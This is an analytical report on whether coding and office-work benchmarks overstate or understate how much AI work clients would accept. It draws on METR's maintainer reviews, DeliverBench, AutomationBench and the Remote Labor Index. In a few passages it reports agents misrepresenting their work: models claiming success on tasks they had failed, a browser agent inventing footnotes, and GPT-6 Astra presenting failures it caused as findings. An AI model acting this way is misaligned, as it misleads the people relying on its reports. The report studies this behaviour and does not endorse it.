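The auditing agent grades severity from 0 to 2. A 0 means no fault, a 1 means a fault that someone with enough expertise could work around, and a 2 means a fault that makes the task unsolvable. The agent must cite the file that contains the evidence and suggest a correction.

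The researchers ran the system on 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. It reported major faults in 25.7% of the tasks and only minor ones in another 15.1%. The rate was 14.1% for coding benchmarks and 38.4% for benchmarks of professional work. The professional benchmarks are closer to what a business would commission, but there were only eight of them.

The auditing agent makes mistakes too, so the researchers checked samples of its findings by hand. They also compared its findings on Terminal-Bench 2, a benchmark of command-line tasks, with 21 faults that the benchmark's maintainers had independently set out to fix.

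| Check | Fully correct | At least partly correct |
|---|---|---|
| 56 major faults it reported in 12 leading benchmarks | 73% | 91% |
| 30 minor faults it reported in the same benchmarks | 63% | 83% |
| 25 major faults it reported in SWE-bench Verified, using records of agents' runs | 92% | 96% |
| Share of the 21 known Terminal-Bench 2 faults that it found | 67% | 81% |

Roughly a quarter of its reports of major faults were therefore not fully right, and it missed some real ones. The overall figure of 25.7% comes from reading the task files alone. On benchmarks where the agent could also read records of runs, the task files alone had revealed only about half of the major faults it found using both. The system seems good enough to show a benchmark's maintainers where to look, but they should read a task before deleting it.

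Removing the faulty tasks raised average scores by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified and by 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2. Scores would rise if the faults mostly caused correct work to fail, but they would also rise if the flagged tasks were harder than the rest, so the increase doesn't show how much correct work was failed. The severity scale rates whether a task is solvable, which makes it better suited to finding tests that are too strict than tests that are too weak.

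### Which error is larger

Most of these studies could find only one kind of error because of the work they inspected. Wang, Pradel and Liu started with patches that had passed, as did Yu and colleagues, so they could find false passes but not false fails. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified started with tasks that o3 often failed, which is where false fails would be. All three could be right about the same benchmark.

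Step 3 depends on which study one believes, as a rough calculation shows. The top agent in Yu and colleagues' comparison passed 394 of the 500 tasks and failed 106. Suppose that 59.4% of those failures were on faulty tasks, as in OpenAI's audit, and that the agent's work on all of those tasks was good. The 63 false fails would then lower its score by 12.6 points. Yu and colleagues' tests rejected passes worth 16.6 points, so false passes would still be more common than false fails. But if only 11% of the agent's passes were wrong, as Wang, Pradel and Liu estimated for other agents, false passes would add 8.7 points and the score would be too low.

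Both sides of this calculation are uncertain, because some of the agent's failed work on faulty tasks would have been bad anyway, and a client might accept some of the patches that Yu and colleagues' tests rejected. Step 3 could be true of SWE-bench Verified, but we can't assume it is.

Other benchmarks have large errors, some raising scores and others lowering them. Zhu and colleagues found that KernelBench, which tests code for graphics processors, overstated the share of correct code by about 31 percentage points because its tests varied too little. In OSWorld, where agents operate a computer, 13 of the 46 tasks in the Chrome browser had stopped working because websites had changed since the benchmark's release. This lowered one agent's score on the Chrome tasks by 28 points.

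Outsiders often can't tell whether a benchmark is wrong, or in which direction. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Epoch AI reviewed eight more benchmarks in October 2026. It rated one "Verified" and three "Flawed", and didn't have enough information to judge the other four.

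## Code that passes tests but that maintainers would not accept

Stricter tests can expose code that behaves wrongly, but maintainers also ask whether a change suits the project and whether others can work on it. In two studies, METR graded patches both with tests and with people, and many of the patches that passed the tests were not ready to merge.

### Fifteen submissions, none ready to merge

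In August 2025, METR tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 issues from two large open-source projects. Fifteen came from stdlib-js, a library of functions for JavaScript programmers, and three from Hypothesis, a testing tool for Python. The projects' maintainers had spent an average of 1.3 hours on each issue. The agent had a basic scaffold and internet access, but METR did not show it the tests the human programmers had written. METR also discarded runs in which the agent found the human solution online.

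The agent's code passed all the tests in 38% of runs, plus or minus 19 points. METR's staff then reviewed 15 submissions by hand, each for a different issue. Four of these had passed the tests, but the staff judged that none of the 15 could be merged without substantial further work.

| Fault | 11 submissions that failed the tests | 4 submissions that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Core functionality missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
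| Major parts lack adequate tests | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or below the project's standard | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting, style-check or type errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems with code quality | 64% | 50% |

Each of the 15 submissions had at least three of these faults, so waiving any one requirement would not have made any of them mergeable. The agent had instructions to run the project's style checks, yet three of the four passing submissions had formatting or similar errors.

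In one issue, the agent had to write a function that cuts a piece out of a text without splitting an emoji in two. Its function passed all 26 tests, and METR judged that it worked just like the human-written one. But it was longer, included needless checks, and did not use a counting function the library already had. It also lacked adequate tests and documentation. METR's staff thought a person could fix all this in 15 minutes.

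They estimated that the four passing submissions needed 26 minutes of repair on average, about a third of the time a maintainer had taken to resolve a typical issue. The average for all 15 submissions was 42 minutes. These are rough guesses by people who did not maintain the projects and who had the human solution to compare with.

Four submissions is also a very small sample. Even if half of all passing submissions were mergeable, a random sample of four would include no mergeable ones about one time in 16.

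### Four maintainers and 296 pull requests

For a larger study, published in March 2026, METR recruited four active maintainers of projects in SWE-bench Verified. Two work on scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, one on Sphinx and one on pytest, a Python testing tool. They reviewed 296 pull requests by five models, of which Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the oldest and Claude Sonnet 4.5 the newest. The patches came from Epoch AI's runs of the benchmark, and 265 of them had passed its tests. The tasks were much smaller than those in the first study, with human fixes that changed about 17 lines on average, compared with more than 500 in the earlier one.

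The maintainers reviewed the patches on GitHub, as they normally would, and METR did not tell them whether a person or a model had written each one. They accepted each patch or requested changes, and gave their main reason. METR made allowances for the agents by removing debugging files they had left behind and asking the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which had been the most common fault among the passing submissions in the first study.

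METR also mixed in 47 human patches that the projects had already merged, and the maintainers accepted only 68% of them. On average, they rated the human patches as 90% of the way to being mergeable, so many of their objections seem to have been about finishing touches.

METR counts a 68% acceptance rate as a score of 100%. If maintainers accept 34% of a model's patches, the model's adjusted score is 34 ÷ 68, or 50%. The test scores need no adjustment because every human patch passed the tests.

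On average, the models' test scores were 34.9 percentage points higher than their raw acceptance rates and 24.2 points higher than their adjusted ones. If T is the average test score and M is the average acceptance rate, then:

T − M = 34.9

T − M/0.68 = 24.2

Solving these gives a test score of about 58% and an acceptance rate of about 23%, or 33% after the adjustment. The maintainers therefore accepted about two in five of the patches that had passed, or closer to three in five after the adjustment. METR rounds this result and says that maintainers would reject roughly half of the passing patches.

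The adjustment is reasonable but imprecise. With only 47 human patches, the true baseline could plausibly be from 55% to 81%, which would put the adjusted gap between about 16 and 30 points. METR's published margins of error don't include this uncertainty. The human patches had also been reviewed before the projects merged them, while the agents' patches were first drafts. A maintainer might also have recognized a human patch, since it was already part of the project.

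### What the maintainers objected to

Some passing patches did not solve the problem in the issue, and some broke other code. Others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. The mix of problems varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests much more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but it also produced more passing patches that the maintainers found didn't work properly. More of Claude Opus 4's rejected patches had only quality problems, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mostly on code quality. GPT-5 was substantially weaker on code quality than Anthropic's models.

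METR checked whether maintainers were rejecting good work over minor problems by counting a patch as a success if the maintainer rated it more than 80% of the way to being mergeable. Around 85% of the human patches met this standard. The models' scores under it were still only about half their test scores.

METR also had maintainers review 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues. They found a valid patch for only one of those issues. This helps show whether tests wrongly pass more patches than they wrongly fail. About 42% of the agents' patches failed the tests, so if one in 27 of those was good, wrongly failed patches would make up less than 2% of all patches.

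METR's sample was small and not random. But even if the true rate were 19%, the top of the 95% confidence interval, false fails would come to about 8 points, or 12 after adjusting for strict reviewers, which is half of the 24-point gap. For these five models on these three projects, false passes clearly outnumbered false fails.

OpenAI's audit found far more faulty tests, but it covered only tasks that a strong model kept failing. Weaker models also fail many tasks with good tests, so METR's figure of one in 27 is probably too low for an agent that scores 80%.

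### Is the gap growing?

In METR's adjusted figures, maintainers' acceptance rose more slowly than test scores, by 9.6 percentage points a year. This is weak evidence that quality is falling behind, because it comes from only five models and the standard error is 5.5 points. Leaving out GPT-5, the only one of the five that was not the best available when it came out, cuts the difference to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. On scikit-learn alone, acceptance rose faster than test scores.

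Acceptance would also rise more slowly than the test score if the quality of passing work stayed the same. For example, if maintainers always accepted half of the code that passes, a rise in the test score from 40% to 70% would raise acceptance from 20% to 35%, a gain of 15 points rather than 30.

METR also expressed the results as time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, at which the model succeeds half the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was about 50 minutes when graded by tests and 8 minutes when graded by maintainers. GPT-5's horizon was slightly longer than Claude Opus 4's when graded by tests (39 minutes versus 35) but shorter when graded by maintainers (2 minutes versus 4). So tests may rank models with similar scores in the wrong order, although these estimates are shaky because most SWE-bench tasks are of similar length.

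In The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, study co-author Joel Becker says that even a tenfold gap closes quickly when AI capabilities double every three to six months. Going from 8 minutes to 50 takes fewer than three doublings, or about 8 to 16 months at that pace. If acceptance improves as fast as test scores, the best models of late 2026 may do as well with maintainers as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did with tests.

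### Why a business might see a different gap

The agents had no chance to revise their work, and each study used only one fairly simple scaffold. METR expects that better instructions would fix many of the quality problems. The maintainers in the second study also lacked continuous integration, which automatically runs a project's tests and style checks on each pull request. METR told them that the patches had passed tests, but they had to check everything else themselves.

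METR points out that the projects in its first study are mature and have hundreds of contributors, so they need strict rules on documentation, style and tests. Much other software doesn't need such strict rules. A firm with one programmer might accept the emoji function that METR would have rejected. It would be less willing to accept a patch that didn't solve the problem, but it would also have fewer people likely to notice the failure. Standards may also loosen as agents write and review more of the code.

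### Evidence on 2026 models

FrontierCode is the closest thing to a repeat of METR's study with newer models. It is a benchmark from Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. More than 20 maintainers wrote its tasks and decided which requirements a pull request must meet for them to accept it. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*, call these requirements blockers. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero, and other patches get a weighted score on a rubric. The grading is automatic and combines ordinary tests, limits on how much code the agent may change, a model judge for style, and a check that the agent's own tests fail on the old code.

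One task asked for a single function to print every warning in a program. When a warning had several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line and printed the rest directly. The user would see no difference, but if a programmer later changed the function to send warnings to a file, only the first line of these warnings would go there. The maintainer had listed printing warnings outside the function as a reason to reject the code.

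In June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest, with 51.8% on all 150 tasks and 34.3% on the hardest 100. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) describes a harder version released in October, on which Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5% and GPT-6 Astra 42.8%.

The 45.5% score is an average of rubric marks, not the share of work that maintainers would accept. It doesn't separate patches that fail tests from patches that work but break a maintainer's other rules. There is also no figure like METR's 68% to show how human patches would do. In 80% of the tasks, Cognition's reference solution differs from the one the project merged, partly because its reviewers found problems in the merged code, so some of the original human patches might score zero too. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* rates an intermediate version "Not enough info".

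In *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026) studied verbosity, one of the maintainers' complaints, in 6,728 passing patches by 18 models on SWE-bench Verified. The typical model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the human programmer, but most of the extra edits were tests and documentation. To find out whether the code itself was bloated, the researchers removed each block in turn and reran the benchmark's tests. They counted a block as unneeded if the tests still passed.

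By this measure, 88.7% of the code in an average agent's patch was necessary, compared with 86.4% for the human programmers. On a second measure, which also compared behaviour with the human repair, the humans scored 4.5 points higher. That measure favours the humans because their own patches are part of the standard. Together, these results give little reason to think that recent agents write much more unnecessary code than people do.

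The agents' tests were also fairly good. When Goel and colleagues planted small bugs in the patched code, the tests that agents had added caught 68% of them, while the benchmark's own tests caught 77%. In METR's first study, all four passing submissions lacked adequate tests. This fault may therefore have become less common, although the two studies used different projects.

### Pull requests in real projects

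Coding agents now submit many pull requests to real projects. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) covers 33,596 of these on GitHub. Maintainers merged 71% of them. Copilot had the lowest merge rate of any agent, at 43%.

That share is far above the two in five that METR's maintainers accepted, but the figures measure different things. People choose which jobs to give an agent, and they can correct its work before submitting it or during review. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites a study by Watanabe and others in which maintainers merged pull requests made with Claude Code less often than those the same developers wrote themselves in the same projects.

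A rejection in a real project doesn't always mean that the code was bad. Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, read 353 rejected pull requests by agents. They found a clear technical failure in 36%. Another 31% were duplicates, had gone stale or had some other process problem, and 33% had no visible reason for rejection.

Maintainers also sometimes merge changes that don't work. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) reports measurements of 30 merged fixes that agents had written to make programs faster. Eighteen delivered the improvement, while nine brought no significant gain or made things worse. Maintainers can judge better than tests whether a project wants some code, but they can miss problems that a good test would catch.

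### When agents can respond to review

Peralta and colleagues also examined 364 pull requests by agents that maintainers had merged. In 28 cases the agent revised its work after a reviewer's comments, and in another 28 a reviewer made the corrections. These revisions mostly concerned missing tests, the setup of automatic checks or the project's conventions, not the core of the change. About 79% of the pull requests were merged without any visible revision of this kind.

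More rounds of review don't help by themselves. Based on a close reading of 60 pull requests, *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026) links success to specific feedback that brings the two sides closer to agreement. Incomplete solutions failed no matter how long the exchange went on.

*UserSWE* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of feedback on current models by giving 11 agents 72 tasks. After each attempt, a simulated user told the agent what was still wrong. GPT-6 Astra resolved 12.5% of the tasks on its first attempt and 81.9% within eight turns. Claude Fable 5.1 went from 31.9% to 76.4%.

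The experiment's design accounts for part of this rise, because the user's first message was often vague and 22 of the tasks contained a second issue that the user raised only later. On 42 ordinary tasks with a full description, Claude Fable 5.1 resolved 78.6% in a single attempt. Grading also relied mainly on tests, so the experiment suggests that agents can use feedback to get a program's behaviour right, but it provides little evidence about whether maintainers would like the code.

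To answer this directly, maintainers would have to review agents' patches, let the agents revise them, and review the revisions. METR suggests a related study comparing how long agents and people take to produce a finished patch.

Feedback also takes the reviewer's time. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds with AI-generated code than with human-written code.

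### Do programmers finish sooner?

METR also measured whether AI saves programmers time. In its 2025 trial, experienced open-source developers listed tasks they planned to do on their own projects, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. According to METR (2026), the tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). Bowley (2026) notes in *METR’s developer productivity research* that the developers had believed AI was speeding them up.

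At the time, the best models could pass 40–52% of SWE-bench Verified. METR considers the slowdown slightly less surprising now that it knows how much passing work maintainers would reject. But poor code can't fully explain the slowdown. The 18 issues in METR's first comparison came from this trial, and based on the repair estimates in that comparison, developers should have saved time. Even the submissions that failed the tests needed only about 48 minutes of repair on average, while a typical issue took 78 minutes from scratch. Developers must also have lost time on things those estimates leave out, such as writing instructions, waiting for the model and reading what it wrote.

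The trial measured how long people took to finish work to their own standard with AI's help, whereas SWE-bench measures whether an agent working alone passes the tests. The trial therefore doesn't show that any benchmark score was wrong, but it does show that a model can get a respectable score without saving people time.

METR began a follow-up in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Tasks took 18% less time with AI for developers who had been in the first trial and 4% less for new recruits, but both confidence intervals include zero. METR calls the data unreliable. Some developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and 30–50% of participants said they had not submitted some tasks for the same reason. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. It thinks developers were probably getting more benefit from AI by early 2026, and that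 the new figures are likely to understate that benefit.

Developers themselves report much larger gains. In METR (2026), a survey published in May, respondents reported a median threefold speed-up. METR's own staff, who know how wrong such estimates were in 2025, reported smaller gains in the value of their work than any other group.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) avoids the problem of developers choosing their own jobs. In this pilot, everyone had eight hours to make the same program run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match the others' eight-hour results. The pilot compares two models, so it doesn't measure how much time either saves over working without AI. A computer can also score this task, since the goal is a shorter running time.

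Evidence from companies suggests that time spent on review offsets some of the gain in coding productivity. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, analysed records of software work at 718 firms that adopted AI tools at different times. Coding productivity rose, but the firms' software output did not rise as much. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of code changes needed revision.

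## Why work that scores well in parts can be unusable as a whole

A maintainer who finds one serious fault in a patch rejects it, however good the rest is. Clients often treat reports, spreadsheets and designs the same way. Many benchmarks of professional work instead score each piece against a rubric and report the average share of criteria met. That average can be high even if clients would accept very little of the work.

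### From an average to an acceptance rate

Suppose a client has 20 criteria, all of them essential, and accepts only work that meets every one. An agent meets each criterion 95% of the time, and its success on one has no bearing on its success on the others. Its average score is 95%, but the chance that a given piece of work meets all 20 is much lower:

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

The client accepts 36% of the work. The agent would have to meet each criterion about 99.5% of the time for the client to accept 90% of it. The table shows acceptance rates for other cases.

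| Essential criteria | Agent meets each 90% of the time | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 59% | 77% | 95% |
| 10 | 35% | 60% | 90% |
| 20 | 12% | 36% | 82% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 8% | 61% |

Errors are rarely independent. An agent that misreads the brief will probably fail several criteria at once, and some jobs are harder than others. If each job has 20 criteria and the client accepts only work that meets all of them, an agent that meets each criterion 95% of the time would have 36% of its work accepted if its errors were independent. If it meets each criterion 99% of the time on half the jobs and 91% on the other half, its average is still 95%, but the client accepts 48% of its work. With the same average, the client could accept as much as 95% of the work, if all the failures fall on the same 5% of jobs, or none of it, if every job fails exactly one criterion.

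Some criteria matter less than others. If only five of the 20 are essential, the client accepts 77% of the work from an agent that meets each criterion 95% of the time. But the essential criteria may be the hard ones. Suppose an agent always meets the 15 minor criteria but meets each of the five essential ones only 80% of the time. Its average score is also 95%, but the client accepts only 33% of its work. Giving the essential criteria more weight lowers this agent's average, but good formatting can still make up for a wrong total.

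If every criterion is essential and all count equally, the share of jobs a client accepts can't be higher than the average score, because every accepted job scores 100%. An average of 65% could then mean that the client accepts anywhere from none of the work to 65% of it. If some criteria are trivial, the acceptance rate can be higher than the average. A client might accept every report even though each misses seven cosmetic points out of 20, which gives an average of 65%.

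Benchmarks that award partial credit can give a high score to work that is unusable as a whole. These are mostly the benchmarks that look more like office work. SWE-bench doesn't have this problem, since a patch must pass every test.

### Epoch AI's attempt to automate its own work

Early in 2026, Epoch AI researcher Anson Ho tried to get AI to do three of his own tasks. By then, according to Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), models had matched industry experts on GDPval, a benchmark of professional tasks, with little visible effect on the economy.

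Three attempts by AI tools each had good parts, but Ho could not use any of the three. Claude Code built a working website for an economic model, but many of its predictions were far from the real model's and some features were missing. Claude Opus 4.5 drafted an article that looked fine on the surface, but after about forty comments over two rounds of feedback, it still had so many small errors that Ho preferred to start again. ChatGPT's browser agent copied the main text of an article into a newsletter and then made up the footnotes.

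Hong and colleagues expanded this into the Epoch Automation Reports. In the October 2026 round, described by Mantell and Stewart, six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres, and research design. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, and about as much background information as a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task, with no human help.

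The rubric lists what Epoch AI would expect of an employee, so a score of 100% means it would be fine to automate the task. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for the best average, 65%. Hong and colleagues count this as failure because Epoch AI would have rejected or revised the work on every task if an employee had submitted it. They also warn that the models may have met the easier criteria, so meeting 65% of them may amount to much less than 65% of the difficulty.

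In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their token limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. An experiment like this could earn marks for its code, analysis and write-up and still mislead anyone who relied on it. In another task, Fable 5.1 had plenty of examples of Epoch AI's graphic style but produced a cluttered chart, while a human designer made a simple one.

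"Rejected or revised" is a demanding standard, though. Editors revise most people's first drafts too, and Ho gave Claude feedback because he usually gets a lot of it himself. The results show that nobody could have used the models' first attempts unchanged, but not how much longer a model's draft would take to fix than a new employee's.

The choice of tasks also affects the result. Epoch AI dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 produces an acceptable chart on the first try most of the time, and staff now partly automate that step. Dropping tasks that models already do well makes sense if the aim is to track what they still can't do, but the average then covers only work they do badly. With the chart task included, the leading models would probably have scored higher and not failed every task.

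*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reported on six models, including the two in its title. None met the standard for employees, although those two lead the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. A strict standard can also hide progress, because a model could go from meeting 65% of the criteria to meeting 95% and still fail, even though its work would take far less time to fix.

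### What gets lost between the stages of a project

Epoch AI's tasks each end with one submission, but a commissioned project often runs for weeks, with new information arriving along the way and several documents that have to agree with each other. For *DeliverBench*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) worked with 13 experts to reconstruct 11 such projects from real materials. The projects include a refinancing, an audit, a set of legal contracts and the interior design of a home.

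Each project has between 6 and 21 subtasks. The agent has to build on its files from earlier subtasks, so its mistakes carry forward unless it corrects them. Almost two thirds of the source files arrive after the project starts, and simulated clients comment on what the agent submits. A model judge scores each submission using only the information available at the time. At the end, it scores the whole package on the quality of each file, whether the files agree, and whether the client could use them for their purpose. Certain fatal faults reduce the final score to zero.

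The seven agent systems averaged between 40.4 and 65.0 out of 100 for their final packages. Claude Opus 5 scored highest, and GPT-5.6 Sol was second with 63.7. Every system scored 11.3 to 18.5 points higher on its intermediate work. In the financial due diligence project, Claude averaged 88.4 on the subtasks and 54.6 on the final package.

The cases that Liu and colleagues examined show how this can happen:

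- In the due diligence project, the client corrected a planned payment from about 48.4 million yuan to 42.5 million. The agent recorded the correction in a note but left the old figure in the schedule that fed the calculations.
- In the audit, the agent's summary admitted that nobody had verified whether the records were complete. Its detailed workpaper still concluded that they were.
- In the interior design project, the client replaced a dressing table with a chest of drawers. The agent noted the change, but its final list of decisions still included keeping the dressing table.
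- In a project to deliver evaluation data, the closing memo confirmed that some calibration data had arrived, while the task list told the recipient to go and get it.

In each case the agent had the right information and wrote it down somewhere, but didn't trace what else had to change. A file can also be correct when the agent submits it and become wrong when the facts change, so work that scores well at the third stage may be wrong by the tenth. In the audit, all seven systems dealt with the reviewers' comments directly, but only four also made the necessary changes to other files. Across all the projects, the systems averaged 75.8 for completeness and 54.4 for usability.

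The drop in scores doesn't measure how much the work deteriorated, because the judge reapplied only 1,150 of the 3,828 intermediate criteria to the final files, and these may have been harder than the rest. The extra checks on the whole package probably don't explain the drop, because the systems generally did better on those checks than on the quality of the individual files.

Agents can also repair earlier failures. In a forensic accounting project, Claude scored zero on the second subtask because it hadn't submitted a workbook. It noticed the missing workbook during the third subtask, rebuilt it with 3,327 transactions, and finished with 84.1, the best score on that project. Multiplying the success rates of the stages would therefore underestimate the chance of a sound final package, which is what the client needs.

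Apart from the fatal faults, the final scores are still averages, not acceptance rates. In a check of three projects by one system, the model judge agreed with experts on 93% of 478 decisions. That may be accurate enough for an average, but if disagreements were independent, the judge and the experts would agree on all of 20 essential criteria only about a quarter of the time. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol also already have successors, which might do better.

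### Strict automated grading of office tasks

The low scores so far come from rubrics, but fixed automated checks can also be strict, as they are in AutomationBench. Zapier, whose software connects other business programs, built it to test whether agents can do routine work across sales, marketing, operations, support, finance and HR.

Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard* describes a task in which a sales deal with Meridian Corp has just closed. The agent has to mark the deal as won and notify the right team. The sales records contain three firms with similar names. The spreadsheets list two exchange rates and two customer tiers, and only the newest of each is valid. The rules on whom to notify are in an old email. The deal is worth €120,000, or $156,000 at the right rate. The agent must also notify a second team, because the parent company's account has an unresolved support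 case.

When the agent stops, a program grades it by checking the simulated company's data, regardless of what the agent said. The program checks that the right deal is marked as won, that two particular teams received an email with the correct details, and that three other teams did not receive the email. The agent gets credit only if all six checks pass. If Zapier averaged the checks instead, an agent that did nothing could get half marks because it emailed none of the three wrong teams.

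These were the best results in each area as of mid-November 2026:

| Area | Best model | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Operations | Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon | 68% |
| Marketing | Gemini 4 Carbon | 64% |
| Finance | Gemini 4 Carbon | 60% |
| Sales | Gemini 4 Argon | 58% |
| Support | Gemini 4 Carbon | 46% |
| HR | Gemini 4 Argon | 39% |

The six scores average about 56%, so no single model in this comparison can have scored much higher overall. Claude Fable 5.1 completed 31.4% of all tasks, with Claude Opus 5 used on about 40% of them because Fable's safety filter had blocked a step. Zapier's comparison by area excludes this combination.

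Even these low scores could overstate how often agents do acceptable work. An agent would pass all six checks for the Meridian task even if it also emailed the notice to the customer or buried the correct figures in a confusing message. The scores could also be too low, because the agent can't ask a colleague which Meridian the request meant, as an employee could. Only comparing the check results with judgments of whether the same work was acceptable could show which error is larger.

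A completion rate also counts all failures equally, although some harm a business much more than others. In an analysis by Zapier, a Claude Opus model had reported success in 72% of its failures, GPT-5.4 in 84% and a Gemini model in 91%. If an agent says it couldn't find an exchange rate, someone can look it up, but if it uses a wrong rate and reports success, the error may go unnoticed for months.

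### When experienced workers rate short texts

People have judged AI's work much more favourably on shorter jobs. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected over 60,000 ratings of work by 41 language models. The jobs were about 12,000 examples of tasks that the US Department of Labor lists for each occupation. Raters with experience of the relevant work scored each response from 1 to 9 according to how a manager would view it.

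A score of 7 means the response is "minimally sufficient", so the manager could use it without edits. An 8 means it is as good as an average worker's, and a 9 means it is better. Across all models and tasks, 60% of responses scored at least 7, 49.7% scored at least 8, and 27% scored 9. The share scoring at least 7 ranged from 49.8% for legal tasks to 69% for written tasks in installation, maintenance and repair.

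These scores come much closer than a rubric average to measuring whether work would be accepted, because each rater judged the whole response. The scores are also rising. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, the best models' success rate rose from 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to over 70% in the third quarter of 2025. If that pace continued, it would reach 88–97% by 2030. Mertens and colleagues consider this a fast scenario because growth in computing power may slow.

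The study also suggests that the simple multiplication at the start of this section exaggerates how quickly success falls as jobs get longer. If a job ten times as long had ten times as many essential criteria, and the model met or missed each one independently, a 60% success rate would fall to 0.6%. In the study's ratings, it fell by less than 7 points, to about 53%. METR's data on software and research tasks show a steeper fall, equivalent to going from 60% to about 34%. Errors must be strongly correlated, or the number of separate ways to fail must grow more slowly than the length of the job.

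Another possibility is that the raters couldn't see all the faults. The researchers told the models to write no more than 700 words, even for jobs that take a person several days. A mistake that would be obvious in a full set of accounts may not show up in a one-page answer. Mertens and colleagues point out that the limit could equally have lowered the models' scores on long jobs by preventing full answers.

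The set-up avoided most of the problems that arose in DeliverBench. Each prompt contained all the information needed, so the models didn't have to search for it, open files or keep several documents consistent. The researchers also used GPT-4 to select tasks where a language model could cut the time needed by at least 10%. The raters scored only the models' work, so there is no human score to compare with the models' 60%. In METR's study, maintainers accepted only 68% of human patches, so 60% may be closer to a typical worker's rate than it seems.

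Some press coverage made the results look worse than they were. A "superior" score, a 9, means that the work is better than an average worker's, and many competent employees would often miss it. Fortune, reporting on an earlier version of the study in April 2026, noted that the models never had more than an even chance of that score and concluded that they would fail more often than not at jobs that need creativity or precision.

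Success rates on complete projects are much lower. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports a best result of 15.8% on the Remote Labor Index, a set of freelance jobs. The tasks, models and graders all differ from those behind the MIT ratings, so comparing the two can't show how much of the gap comes from having to assemble a whole deliverable. A business that supplies all the facts and wants a one-page letter is in much the same position as the MIT raters, but DeliverBench is more relevant to one that wants a refinancing package.

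## Business projects judged by people

In the Remote Labor Index, people decide whether a client would accept an agent's finished project. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and Scale AI, which supplies data for training and testing models, built the benchmark from jobs freelancers had already done. No automated test contributes to the score, so faulty or narrow tests can't distort it.

### How the Index works

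Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, started from the 64 categories of work on Upwork, a website where clients hire freelancers. They left out work that needs physical labour, conversation with the client or a long wait for results. They then advertised for past work and bought 550 projects from 358 experienced freelancers, for an average of $41 each. After checking these, they discarded many and added some work from elsewhere, which left 240 projects in 23 categories. The largest categories include video, 3D modelling, graphic design, games, audio and architecture.

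Each project consists of a brief, the input files and the work the freelancer delivered, which a client had usually paid for. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200. A few very large projects raise the averages to 28.9 hours and $633.

One brief is for a browser game called Mega Merge, in which players drop objects into a box and identical objects merge. A program could easily check the brief's requirement that the game's files total less than 5 MB, but the requirement that merging make a "distinct, gratifying" sound would be harder to check automatically.

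An evaluator reads the brief, compares the agent's work with the freelancer's and chooses one of three verdicts:

1. The agent's work is worse, and a reasonable client would not accept it.
2. It satisfies the brief as well as the freelancer's work does, and the client would accept it.
3. The client would accept it, and it is better overall than the freelancer's.

Each project's verdict is decided by a majority of three evaluators. The headline score, the automation rate, is the share of projects with a verdict of 2 or 3. Mazeika and colleagues considered using a detailed rubric for each project, but found that work could satisfy a rubric and still fall short of professional standards, particularly in design.

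Evaluators agreed with each other 94.4% of the time, but this is weak evidence that their judgments were reliable, because they rejected nearly everything. Two people who each accepted 2.5% of the projects at random would agree about 95% of the time. The researchers' own checks are more informative. They re-examined all the work that evaluators had accepted and a random sample of 50 projects, and found no wrongly rejected work in the sample. The sample was small, so evaluators could still have wrongly rejected up to 5.8% of the work, which would raise the score from 2.5% to about 8%.

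The standard is also a little stricter than acceptance, since a client could accept work slightly worse than the freelancer's. Evaluators had instructions not to penalize an agent for minor flaws that the freelancer's work shared. But nobody had a second freelancer do the same projects, so we don't know how often a competent person would meet the standard. METR's maintainers accepted only 68% of human patches, and competent freelancers would probably also miss the standard on some of these projects.

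### What went wrong in the first study

The best agent in the first study, published in October 2025, was Manus, a commercial product that succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. These projects were cheaper than average. Freelancers had earned $1,720 for them, out of $143,991 for the whole set.

Mazeika and colleagues sorted the faults in roughly 400 evaluations into four types, which overlap:

- **Poor quality (45.6% of the work):** drawings made of basic shapes, for example, or robotic voice-overs.
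- **Incomplete work (35.7%):** one video lasted eight seconds instead of eight minutes.
- **Corrupt, empty or unusable files (17.6%).**
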